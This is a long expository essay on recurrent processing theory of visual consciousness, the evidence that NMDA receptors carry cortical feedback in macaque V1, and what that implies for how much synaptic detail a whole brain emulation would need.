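# NMDA receptors in cortical feedback, and the synaptic detail a brain emulation needs under recurrent processing theory

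## Recurrent processing, two glutamate receptors and brain emulation

Recurrent processing theory tries to explain how the brain produces conscious vision. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed it largely from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. According to the theory, a first wave of activity runs from the eye up through the visual areas and extracts a great deal of information without producing any experience. Experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and neurons within an area influence their neighbors.

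All of these signals cross synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical transmitter onto another. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex use the transmitter glutamate, and the receiving neuron has two main kinds of fast receptor for it, AMPA and NMDA receptors, which behave differently. Some experiments suggest that the returning activity depends especially on NMDA receptors. This matters for whole brain emulation, the proposed copying of a brain into software, because its builders must decide how much detail of each synapse to include.

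### The path of a flashed figure

When a small textured square appears on a screen in front of a monkey, signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, where the earliest neurons respond after about 40 milliseconds. From V1 the activity spreads to V2, then to areas such as V4 (shape and color) and MT (motion), and on to the temporal lobe, where some neurons respond selectively to faces or other whole objects. This first pass is called the feedforward sweep, and Lamme (2015), in *The Crack of Dawn*, says it takes 100 milliseconds or less in total. The timing in intermediate areas is less certain. Published latencies for V4 range from 72 to 159 milliseconds, and the upper end is hard to reconcile with evidence that the brain can recognize a complex scene within 80 to 150 milliseconds.

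Each neuron along the way responds to particular features. A V1 neuron responds to light in one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and fires most when a line in that patch has a particular orientation. Higher neurons pool the output of lower ones and so respond to more complex features. Lamme holds that all of this goes on without experience. His main evidence, reported in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020), is that responses to orientation, motion, color and even faces persist under anesthesia and under masking, in which a second picture follows the first so quickly that the viewer never sees the first.

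Feedback connections also carry activity from higher areas to lower ones, well before the higher areas have finished responding. Horizontal connections link neurons within one area, and in V1 they mostly join neurons that prefer similar orientations. "Recurrent processing" covers activity along both kinds of connection, as it does in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, a more recent study in people.

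The feedforward sweep overlaps somewhat with the recurrent processing that follows it. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* showed people pictures in very quick succession and found a first wave of responses that peaked at about 100 milliseconds. That leaves little time for feedback from the top of the hierarchy but enough for local recurrent circuits to contribute, so early responses are mostly but not purely feedforward.

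Feedback fibers conduct at about 3.5 meters per second, as fast as feedforward fibers and roughly ten times faster than horizontal ones. Lamme estimates that information must cross about 20 millimeters of cortex before a V1 neuron can reflect whether its receptive field lies on a figure or on the background. Crossing that distance takes about 6 milliseconds by feedback fiber and nearly 60 by horizontal fiber. Conduction along feedback fibers is therefore too fast to explain how long activity takes to return by that route. The activity must spend most of that time in the neurons and synapses along the way, perhaps going around more than once.

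Lamme has divided the process into four stages:

1. Activity runs forward through the visual areas only.
2. It still runs only forward, but it gets as far as motor and prefrontal cortex, so that an unseen stimulus can affect what a person does.
3. The visual areas exchange signals with one another.
4. The exchange takes in the frontal and parietal areas that support report, memory and deliberate control.

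(Lamme's 2020 review also numbers four stages, but those rank how visible a stimulus is.) The theory places experience at stage 3. Closer to Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* identifies this as the difference from global workspace theory, a rival in which a stimulus becomes conscious only at stage 4, when the rest of the brain gains access to it. If Lamme is right, people can consciously see things they cannot report.

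The theory has been stated in stronger and weaker forms. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, a paper about consciousness in lab-grown neural tissue, attributes to Lamme the view that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) more cautiously wrote that the feedforward sweep is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness" and that recurrent processing is necessary "in many cases". In his 2020 review, Lamme concedes that necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish in practice, and that researchers mostly find correlations.

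### Figure-ground modulation

Studying any of this in a single neuron requires a signal in early visual cortex that the feedforward sweep could not have produced by itself. Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, found a good candidate by recording from V1 in awake macaques while they viewed a screen full of short line segments or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines had a different orientation from the rest, or the dots moved in a different direction. The patch differed in no other way, such as brightness or color, but it pops out as a square lying on a background. The monkeys' task was to look at the square.

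The stimulus lets the experimenter change whether a V1 neuron's receptive field lies on the square or on the background without changing the lines inside it. The receptive field covers about one degree of the visual field, perhaps half the width of a thumb at arm's length, and the square is larger than that. If the square covers the receptive field with left-leaning lines, the experimenter can then move the square elsewhere and fill the background with left-leaning lines, so that the receptive field contains exactly what it did before. If the neuron now responds differently, the difference must have come from outside its receptive field.

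The two responses are identical for about the first 100 milliseconds after the display appears. After that, the neuron fires more when its lines belong to the figure. This extra, delayed response is called figure-ground modulation. Lamme found it in almost every cell. It was present wherever the receptive field lay inside the square and absent outside, even close to the border, which rules out the explanation that V1 simply responds to edges.

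The modulation does start at the border of the square, though, and then fills in the middle. Lamme describes a later experiment in which he and his colleagues surgically removed much of the cortex above V2, including V4 and MT. The border enhancement survived, but the filling-in disappeared. He concludes that the border signal comes from horizontal connections within V1, or from exchange with V2, while the signal in the middle needs feedback from higher areas. This result is the best reason to treat the late response as a sign of feedback, but a lesion of that size is imprecise, and gentler interventions have given mixed results. Other researchers found that short- and medium-range contextual effects in V1 did not change when they silenced part of V2, but that cooling MT changed the early part of the response.

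The late response also tracks whether the animal detects the figure. In one experiment, monkeys kept their eyes still, as if the screen were uniform, on about 8% of the trials that contained a figure. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that activity later than 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed on such trials. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, reported that anesthesia suppresses it too. Global workspace theory could also explain the missed figures, since an eye movement is itself a report and a weak signal in V1 might fail to reach the areas that issue reports. The result therefore fits Lamme's theory but doesn't favor it over global workspace theory.

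### AMPA and NMDA receptors

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the terminal releases glutamate into a narrow gap, and the glutamate binds to receptors on the far side. AMPA and NMDA receptors are both proteins with a channel running through them. When the channel opens, positive ions flow into the receiving neuron and depolarize it, raising its voltage from the resting level toward the point where it fires.

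When glutamate binds to an AMPA receptor, current begins at once and fades within a few milliseconds. An emulation could replace the receptor with a single number, the size of this brief current, and lose little detail.

An NMDA receptor is harder to replace with a number. Its current builds more slowly and lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so inputs arriving at different moments can add up. The current also depends on the state of the receiving neuron. Near resting voltage, magnesium ions plug the channel, and glutamate alone produces very little current. Depolarization drives the magnesium out, so the receptor passes a strong signal only when glutamate arrives and the neuron is already active. Silent synapses, for example, have NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors in the membrane, and they transmit almost nothing to a resting neuron.

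This attracted people who think about feedback. The feedforward sweep has to excite neurons that were quiet a moment ago. AMPA receptors are suited to this, and *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* attributes the excitation in this first phase mainly to them. Feedback reaches neurons that the sweep has already excited. If its role is to strengthen existing responses without creating responses to things that are not there, a receptor that works only on active neurons seems well suited to it.

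This account is plausible reasoning rather than evidence, so it calls for a little suspicion. The two receptors usually sit side by side at the same synapse, including at feedforward synapses, so the anatomy does not separate them into one for feedforward input and one for feedback. An ordinary firing threshold also already makes a weak input count for more when other inputs have brought the neuron close to firing. The direct evidence begins with a 2012 experiment in which a drug that blocks NMDA receptors weakened figure-ground modulation in monkeys.

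Such a drug, called an antagonist, prevents a receptor from passing on its signal. Some antagonists, like the APV used in that experiment, occupy the site where glutamate would bind. Others, like the anesthetic ketamine, block the open channel. Either kind lets an experimenter remove one component of transmission without changing the wiring diagram, and the other receptors at the synapse can still work. A simplified emulation would make roughly the same change permanently.

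### Emulation and its levels of detail

The standard reference on whole brain emulation is still Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report that came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They describe the idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish simulation, which reproduces outward results, from emulation, which reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results, at some suitable level of description.

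Brain emulation is feasible only if there is some level of detail below which the brain's workings can be simplified without changing what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation. Software can emulate an old computer by reproducing the bits in its memory and ignoring the voltages in its transistors, because the computer's logic does not depend on the electrical details. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without modeling the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom think the synapse is one place where the brain's cut-off might lie. A simplified model of the effects on signals and synaptic strengths would then replace the detailed chemistry.

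They set out eleven levels at which one could model a brain, and from level 4 down each adds to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole areas as functional modules, and their connections |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
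| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, firing properties, changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channel types and states, currents, voltages: **receptor types enter here** |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are |
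| 10 | Stochastic behavior of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The roadmap's table does not name AMPA or NMDA receptors, but both are ion channels, and channel types first appear at level 5. At level 4, a synapse may be modeled only as a strength that rises and falls with use. The two levels are not strictly separate in practice, since a modeler can give a level 4 neuron one fast and one slow synaptic current without adding any other level 5 detail.

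An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6, though two participants hoped for something coarser and two suspected that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The receptor question falls within the consensus range. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that synapses with only a weight are too simple, and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what is known, but they say this about learning, not feedback. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later objected that the document dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structure. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he said it left aside the problem of working out how an unknown system functions, which he considers fundamental to any question about levels.

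The roadmap's success criteria include a "mind emulation", which would have the same kind of subjective states as the original brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom decline to examine that criterion because of the difficulties surrounding consciousness. Their levels are a judgment about what it takes to reproduce brain activity and behavior, not subjective experience.

Suppose that Lamme's theory is true, and that someone scans a brain, recovers every connection and its strength, and runs an emulation whose connections have a strength and perhaps a delay but no receptor types. The feedforward sweep still works, so the emulation sorts faces from houses and may even name them. But if feedback activity depends on the properties of NMDA receptors, it may never build up, in which case the theory implies that the emulation has no visual experience. This might not show in its behavior, because much of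 vision works without experience in ordinary people too.

Many philosophers think that a being's capacity for experience, and above all for suffering, gives it moral status. The theory is about vision, and visual experience alone may not matter much morally. But NMDA receptors occur throughout the cortex, and if an emulation lost all its experience in this way, its owners might protect something that has no experience. The opposite mistake would be to conclude that an emulation has no experience because its synapses are crude, when its retuned generic connections sustain the same exchange of signals and it does see.

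## Deciding what the theory asks of a synapse

Whether an emulation needs NMDA receptors depends on what Lamme's theory requires of feedback, and the phrase "recurrent processing" leaves that open. There are at least four ways to read it:

1. The loop reading: any feedback within the visual system is enough for visual experience.
2. The organization reading: the feedback has to organize the scene, for instance by separating figure from ground, and it has to do so in time.
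3. The plasticity reading: the feedback also has to set off the NMDA-dependent processes that change the strength of synapses.
4. The receptor reading: the feedback has to pass through actual receptor proteins, and something that only behaves like them will not do.

A network of simple synapses satisfies the loop reading if it has even one feedback connection. No software can satisfy the receptor reading, however detailed it is, because a program contains no proteins. The choice between simple and detailed synapses therefore matters only under the organization and plasticity readings.

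### What Lamme has written

Lamme and Roelfsema tied recurrence to grouping from the start. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, they argue that the feedforward sweep groups combinations of features the brain is already wired for, but that recurrent processing is needed before an object's features are "attentively grouped" and the object can enter consciousness. A recurrent loop that didn't group features would therefore not fill the role they describe.

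The best support for the loop reading came a few years later, when Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, suggested that we could simply define consciousness as recurrent processing. He wanted brain measurements to count for as much as people's reports, because a report also depends on attention, memory and language. Split-brain patients, for example, may deny seeing an object and then draw it with the left hand. He compared the new definition to classing dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal, despite how they look.

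The sodium comparison could support the receptor reading, since sodium is a metal because of how its atoms behave together, and a computer model of sodium conducts no electricity. But Lamme probably did not mean to go that far. He said he was advocating the approach, not claiming that his definition was ultimately correct, and he asked for recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", which is more than a loop. He also listed as an open question which aspect of recurrence matters. Perhaps it only keeps high-level neurons active for longer, and the longer activity produces experience. He proposed to test this by interrupting feedback to V1 with a magnetic pulse while recording from face-selective cells in the temporal lobe. If duration proved crucial, a slow receptor might supply some of it without a loop. Lamme included NMDA receptors in the same list, as a lead toward explaining why recurrence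 should produce experience, and cited Hans Flohr, who had proposed an NMDA theory of consciousness.

*The Crack of Dawn* adds the requirement about time. In the section *Is it all about distance, or time?*, Lamme proposes that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over space and time, but he doesn't specify how far or how long. He cites an experiment by Faivre and Koch (2014), who hid moving stimuli from awareness and measured their effect on visible stimuli shown afterward. Participants still integrated the hidden motion over intervals of 100 milliseconds, but not over 400 or more. He also cites recordings from brain-damaged patients, in which signals shared over 10 centimeters or more distinguished minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. That distance is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because it is five times what figure-ground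 modulation requires and reaches well outside the visual cortex, where Lamme thinks local exchange is already enough. The two distances may not be closely comparable, since the shorter comes from macaque cortex and the longer from electrodes on human scalps, but neither gives an emulation builder a threshold.

A masking experiment helps show what "in time" means. Lamme describes it in *Integration*, another section of the same work. Monkeys had to find a textured square that a second pattern soon replaced. When the second pattern followed within 50 milliseconds, they performed at chance and V1 showed no figure-ground modulation, though its neurons still responded to the orientation of the lines. With longer intervals, performance and modulation recovered together. The feedback therefore has to build up before new input replaces the old. For an emulation, this is a matter of relative timing.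 Running the whole model and its visual input at a tenth of natural speed changes nothing relevant, but slowing only the feedback makes it arrive too late.

The main problem with the loop reading is that loops are everywhere. Lamme takes this up in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), where he notes that many theories seem to grant experience to all beings or even to lifeless objects. He asks whether such theories need "missing ingredients" to set a lower bound on the beings or devices that qualify. The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch leaves a similar gap in *A new low*. He describes the theory as holding that recurrent loops in visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness, provided that certain background conditions are met. A receptor could be a missing ingredient or a background condition, but someone would have to argue that it is.

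Lamme's clearest statement comes from a 2022 debate between proponents of rival theories. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) published it with a table in which each proponent set out their theory's commitments. Under metaphysics, the entry for recurrent processing theory is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The entry adds that the functions in question "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". The key computation is perceptual organization, integration and inference, achieved through interactions between units that represent single features. The table also lists perceptual learning and the selective activation of NMDA receptors, each qualified by "possibly".

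This is the organization reading, and the words "happen to" may push it further than Lamme intends. If recurrence is just how most brains organize scenes, a system that organized them another way might see without feedback. That is hard to reconcile with his 2006 proposal to define consciousness as recurrent processing. The later wording does fit the evidence he now stresses. In one experiment that Mudrik and colleagues include in his account, people looked at Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs create an illusory shape. The researchers could read the contrast of the discs from activity in visual cortex whether or not a mask followed. The signal for the illusory shape disappeared with masking but survived the attentional blink, a brief period after a first target when people miss a second one. Lamme concludes that integration goes with seeing and does not critically depend on attention.

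Lamme argues in *The impact of conscious vision on the brain*, also part of *The Crack of Dawn*, that conscious processing triggers plasticity, but he concedes that the link between consciousness and learning is controversial. His words thus support the organization reading best, though he treats plasticity as a serious possibility. The loop reading rests mainly on one bold sentence, and he doesn't commit to the receptor reading in any of these works.

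### Indicators for artificial systems

Researchers applying the theory to computers also had to choose how to interpret it. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems from each of several scientific theories of consciousness. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single one is decisive.

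"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" takes two indicators from recurrent processing theory. The first is that a system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence, meaning that they repeatedly apply the same operation to its earlier results. The second is that these modules produce organized, integrated perceptual representations, for example of objects separated from a background and spatially related to each other. These indicators correspond closely to the loop and organization readings. Algorithmic recurrence is easy to find, since ordinary recurrent neural networks have had it for decades. Organized perception is a stricter requirement, because a network can label a picture correctly from bits of texture without finding the boundaries between objects.

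Neither indicator mentions receptors because Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If it is true, an NMDA receptor can matter only through the computation it helps to perform. Their list therefore isn't evidence that receptors are dispensable, since their assumption had already ruled out reading the theory as requiring the receptors themselves. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a 2025 follow-up, presents the indicators as a way to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, based on the theories one takes seriously. It doesn't try to prove computational functionalism either.

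The assumption also leaves open which computation matters. A synapse could be described as computing the product of an input and a weight, or as computing the sum of its inputs over 100 milliseconds whenever the receiving cell is active. Only the second resembles what an NMDA receptor does. So even a convinced computational functionalist needs a way to find out how much synaptic detail the relevant computation includes.

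### The removal criterion

Under the removal criterion, a synaptic detail is needed if a model without it cannot produce the activity that the theory identifies with experience, even after the modeler refits the other parameters.

The detail *d* is needed for the activity *A* if no setting of the remaining parameters produces *A* without *d*. One working setting is enough to show that *d* is dispensable. It is harder to show that *d* is needed, because another setting might succeed where one has failed, so that claim always depends on how thoroughly someone has searched.

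For the test to be valid, the modeler has to fix *A* in advance, for a fair range of images, because otherwise any leftover activity could count as success. Refitting may also change the values of parameters but not add new parts. Otherwise, a modeler could remove the NMDA receptor and then restore its time course by giving each "generic" connection a second, slower current.

The lesion experiment described earlier is a simple test of whether one detail, feedback from higher areas, is needed. Without those areas, the filling-in of the figure disappeared and only the border enhancement remained. This suggests that the feedback is needed but does not prove it, because the surgeons could not retune the remaining horizontal connections to see whether they could produce the filling-in on their own.

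A modeler could delete the feedback and strengthen the horizontal connections until the enhancement spreads inward from the border. Horizontal fibers are slow, but they are fast enough to produce a response this late, so the delay alone does not rule out such a model. The refitted model might pass for a plain square on a plain background.

A harder image could expose a model that simply fills in whatever a border encloses. *Integration* describes displays that used depth cues to make a patch of texture either a square floating in front of a moat or part of the background, seen through a frame that hovered in front. V1 neurons responded more to the patch when it was the figure, although the lines in their receptive fields were the same. Because a border surrounds the patch in both versions, the model will wrongly treat the patch as the figure in the frame version. Adding depth signals from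 within V1 might fix this, and the modeler has to try that before she can say that feedback from higher areas is needed.

The same reasoning applies to receptors. A drug such as APV blocks NMDA receptors in a cortex that development and experience have tuned to use them. If figure-ground modulation then weakens, that cortex relies on the receptors for it, but a cortex tuned from the start to work without them might still produce it. Activity can also last in a loop of fast synapses, because each pass renews it, and a modeler who removes the slow NMDA current can compensate by strengthening the fast one.

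However, refitting the connections to make up for a missing receptor changes their strengths from those the scan recovered. The emulation might then see perfectly well, but differently from the person whose brain it was meant to reproduce. A detail can therefore be worth keeping even if experience as such doesn't require it.

More fundamentally, the criterion tests only for activity and relies on the theory for the claim that this activity comes with experience. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* argues against Lamme that if reports cannot show that phenomenal consciousness is absent, only recurrent processing is left to show that it is present, and it becomes unclear how anyone could test the theory. No experiment on a model can solve this problem. The criterion also cannot help judge the receptor reading, because if *A* is defined as activity that passes through real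 receptors, every model fails automatically. Whether a functional copy could replace real receptors is a question for philosophical argument.

### Replacing receptors one at a time

The best-known argument that a functional copy of a brain would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the neurons did. He concluded that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization must have the same experiences. By organization he meant the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, described in enough detail to determine how the whole system behaves.

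The argument also works with a smaller part. Suppose a surgeon replaces one NMDA receptor at a synapse in V1 with an artificial channel. The channel responds to glutamate, magnesium and voltage exactly as the receptor did, with the same slow timing, and passes the same ions in the same amounts. The neuron's voltage therefore follows the same course, and the neuron fires at the same times. Few people would expect the person's experience to change.

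Suppose the surgeon continues until no natural NMDA receptor remains. Every neuron still fires as it would have, so the person still picks out the square, calls it vivid and sincerely believes it. If the receptor reading is true, the visual experience must have gone by the end. It could have vanished all at once, in which case replacing a single receptor among trillions ended it. Or it could have faded, in which case the person at some stage had only a washed-out experience and, despite reasoning well, judged it to be vivid. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and infers that the experience stays as it was.

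He adds a variation in which someone flips a switch back and forth between a natural circuit and its artificial duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the colors the person sees would change with every flip. The person could never notice, because the rest of the brain works the same way in both positions.

I think this argument is somewhat less convincing to people who accept recurrent processing theory than to others, because it relies on a close tie between a person's experience and their beliefs about that experience.

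Lamme has already loosened the tie between experience and report by allowing experiences that people cannot report. But the person with artificial receptors would report visual experiences they do not have. Patients with Anton syndrome, who are blinded by damage to visual cortex, do something similar when they insist that they can see, but they also confabulate and misjudge their surroundings, which the person in the thought experiment does not.

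Even if the argument succeeds, it does not justify leaving the receptor out, because the artificial channel reproduces the receptor's time course and voltage dependence, and a generic connection reproduces neither. To defend generic connections with this argument, a builder has to apply it to whole neurons and say that if a simplified neuron fires exactly when the original would have, its internal details make no difference to the rest of the brain. The thought experiment assumes that a neuron with generic connections can do this, but whether it can is an empirical question.

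### Could anything else play the receptor's part?

The surgeon's artificial channel may be harder to make than the story suggests. Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a part does constrains what it can be made of. She thinks neuroscience has found neurons doing so much that very different materials are much less likely to be able to perform the same function than functionalists usually expect.

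An NMDA receptor does more than pass current. It admits calcium, which acts on enzymes near the channel's inner mouth and so helps to change the synapse's strength. It opens only after glycine or D-serine has bound along with glutamate, and zinc and acidity both reduce its current. Its inner end binds other proteins and helps to keep them in place, and the cell can move the receptor, remove it or exchange its subunits. A substitute that did all of this, in the same space and for the same reasons, might have to be an NMDA receptor or something chemically very close to it.

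Cao's point challenges the replacement argument without refuting functionalism, since function could be all that matters even if only one kind of thing can perform it. If the surgeon's device copies only the current, it changes the functional organization at a finer grain, and Chalmers's principle no longer guarantees the same experience. A device that copies everything may be impossible to build from anything but protein.

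Functionalists can reply that most of the difficulty comes from fitting an artificial part into a living cell, where it has to interact with real calcium and real enzymes. In an emulation the rest of the cell is simulated too, so a simulated receptor only has to affect simulated enzymes in the right way. Functionalists can also deny that every fine-grained effect belongs to the function that matters. A heart makes sounds as well as pumping blood, but an artificial heart can be silent. On the organization reading, the relevant function is to help the visual areas put a scene together, so an effect of zinc that never alters this can be left out. This second argument depends on the theory having picked the right function.

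Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, has such doubts. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a computational role from the mechanism that fills it, which he calls its realizer. Computational functionalists hold that the role is sufficient for consciousness. Block argues that they have neglected a serious alternative, that consciousness also requires certain mechanisms below the level of computation. For example, adding up inputs that arrive close together while the cell is active would be a role. Ions crossing a membrane through a glutamate-gated protein would be one realizer of it, and a program that updates a number would be another. If consciousness requires the biological realizer, a perfect simulation of the role has no experience.

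He doesn't claim to have shown this. He describes a tension in how people judge such cases. Those who judge by roles will tend to favor sophisticated AI, and those who judge by realizers will tend to favor simple animals, whose nervous systems are made of much the same materials as ours. He says existing theories are neutral about "meat". Lamme's entry in the table from Mudrik and colleagues supports this, since it combines functionalism with the suggestion that the basic mechanisms of experience could extend to insects.

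Insects also pose a problem for a receptor reading that requires NMDA receptors specifically. They have these receptors, but their brains use acetylcholine, not glutamate, for most fast excitation. Anyone who thinks that bees have visual experience, and that experience requires feedback through NMDA receptors, needs some evidence that feedback in the bee brain uses those receptors.

A functionalist can also make this point using only the monkey's visual cortex. Feedforward synapses contain NMDA receptors too, and Lamme holds that the feedforward sweep produces no experience, so the presence of the protein, or even current through it, cannot be sufficient for experience. A defender of the receptor reading has to say that the protein matters only when it takes part in recurrent processing, and then explain why the protein should add anything to that processing. Lamme argued similarly against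 global workspace theory in 2006, saying it was hard to see why frontal neurons should make such a difference, given that neurons at the front and back of the head all fire the same action potentials.

The receptor reading therefore remains possible but has little positive support, and Block's general argument does not single out NMDA receptors from the rest of a neuron's chemistry. For someone who accepts the reading anyway, adding time courses, magnesium block and calcium to the software's synapse model would bring the emulation no closer to experience. The emulation would need hardware that contains the receptors themselves.

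## Finding which receptor carries feedback in visual cortex

Under the organization reading, a builder first needs to know whether, in real brains, the signals that separate a figure from its background reach V1 neurons through NMDA receptors. A wiring diagram can't show this, because NMDA and AMPA receptors usually sit at the same synapses. Researchers have tested it by applying tiny amounts of an antagonist to the visual cortex of awake monkeys and recording how the responses of nearby neurons changed.

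### Blocking each receptor in V1

Self, Kooijmans and colleagues, including Lamme, ran the central experiment in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012). Their monkeys looked for a textured figure and reported it by moving their eyes to it.

The team recorded from all the layers of V1 using a probe with contacts at many depths, and injected each drug under pressure at the border between layers 4 and 5. Layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus. The injection site matters, and Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013) returned to it in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* to explain why their own results differed.

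The team tried three antagonists. CNQX blocks AMPA receptors. APV blocks NMDA receptors in general, while ifenprodil blocks only those containing GluN2B, a subunit that makes the current decay more slowly.

| Drug | Receptors it blocks | Effect on the visual response | Effect on figure-ground modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNQX | AMPA | Strong reduction | None |
| APV | NMDA | Slight reduction | Reduction |
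| Ifenprodil | NMDA with GluN2B | Increase | Reduction |

The results with CNQX and ifenprodil make it unlikely that APV reduced modulation simply by weakening the neurons' responses overall. CNQX weakened the responses much more than APV did, yet left modulation unchanged. With ifenprodil, the neurons lost modulation even though they responded more strongly to the picture.

The drug also reached only a small piece of V1. The higher areas still received normal signals from everywhere else, so they could presumably locate the figure and send feedback as usual. The modulation therefore weakened because of a change where the feedback arrived in V1. A general anesthetic doesn't allow that inference because it acts on the whole brain.

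Ifenprodil blocks an excitatory receptor, so it is odd that it makes neurons fire more. One possible reason is that GluN2B receptors help excite inhibitory neurons, so the drug weakens the inhibition of other neurons. It is also unclear how many of these receptors sit at synapses in adult V1. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *NMDA Receptors Subserve Persistent Neuronal Firing during Working Memory* (2013), note that in many parts of the adult brain GluN2A predominates at synapses and GluN2B has moved outside them. They also cite recordings from adult rat brain slices in which the GluN2B current was larger in prefrontal cortex than in V1. Monkeys may differ from rats, but the ifenprodil result alone doesn't show that an emulation needs the slow GluN2B subunit at feedback synapses in V1.

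As Herrero and colleagues point out, a drug injected at that depth acts most strongly in layers 4 and 5, and any change in the layers above might result from changes below. Most feedback to macaque V1 comes from V2, and *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, a review, reports that those axons end in layers 1, 2 and 5. CNQX may therefore have blocked many AMPA receptors at the thalamic input but few at the feedback synapses near the surface. If so, the fact that the modulation survived doesn't show that feedback can work without AMPA receptors.

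The experiment provides much stronger evidence that figure-ground modulation depends on NMDA receptors in V1 than that it doesn't depend on AMPA receptors. Only the NMDA claim is relevant to generic connections.

### Enriched synapses or depolarized neurons

There are two good explanations of why an NMDA blocker should weaken the modulation and mostly spare the first response.

One explanation is enrichment, meaning that feedback synapses may have a higher ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors than feedforward synapses. People usually mean this when they say that feedback "uses" NMDA receptors.

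The other possible explanation is depolarization. NMDA receptors may be spread fairly evenly over all the excitatory synapses and differ only in when they pass current. Because of the magnesium block, the same mixture of receptors would pass little NMDA current during the feedforward sweep and much more once the sweep has activated the neuron. APV would then mainly reduce the late part of the response, even if feedback synapses were no different from other excitatory synapses.

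An emulation would need different details under each of these explanations. If enrichment is right, the builder has to know which receptors each connection has, or at least which pathway the connection belongs to. With that information, she might need only two types of connection, one fast and one slow, each with a fixed strength.

If the depolarization explanation is right, she doesn't need to know which receptors each pathway uses, because every excitatory synapse can have the same mixture. But the effect of an input must then depend on the receiving neuron's voltage, and a synapse with a fixed strength can't reproduce that, however slowly its current decays. Only refitting the model can show whether an ordinary firing threshold could replace this voltage dependence.

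Both explanations could be true at once, which would be the least convenient outcome for the builder.

The CNQX result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the depolarization explanation. If AMPA current clears the magnesium, then a drug that strongly reduces AMPA current should leave more NMDA receptors blocked and weaken the modulation too. Self and colleagues saw no such effect, but the drug's block was only partial and the neurons still responded, so enough depolarization may have remained. The enrichment explanation has the same problem, because magnesium would also block the extra NMDA receptors at a feedback synapse.

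### Horizontal input and local amplification

APV blocks the NMDA receptors it reaches, whether the glutamate came from V2, a neighboring column of V1 or the thalamus. The loss of figure-ground modulation is therefore evidence about feedback only to the extent that the modulation comes from feedback.

The lesion experiment described earlier suggests that this is true of the middle of the figure but not its border. Many researchers are reluctant to conclude more than that. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, a drug study in people, calls both kinds of input "recurrent processing" because their relative contributions to figure-ground segregation have not yet been separated. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* describes the same division among studies of contextual effects in general, some of which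 point to higher areas and others to horizontal connections.

Recordings across the layers help a little in separating feedback from other inputs, because feedforward, horizontal and feedback axons end at different depths and their signals arrive at different times. Figure-ground modulation is strongest in the superficial and deep layers and weakest in layer 4, which roughly matches where feedback axons from V2 end. But horizontal connections are also dense in the superficial layers, so the match doesn't rule them out.

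Alternatively, feedback may arrive mostly through AMPA receptors and then be amplified by the local circuit. A small extra input from V4 could make a group of V1 neurons slightly more active. Those neurons excite each other, and if their mutual connections rely on NMDA receptors, the slight difference grows over the next hundred milliseconds to the size that the electrode records. APV would abolish most of the modulation in this case too, but without blocking the feedback where it enters V1.

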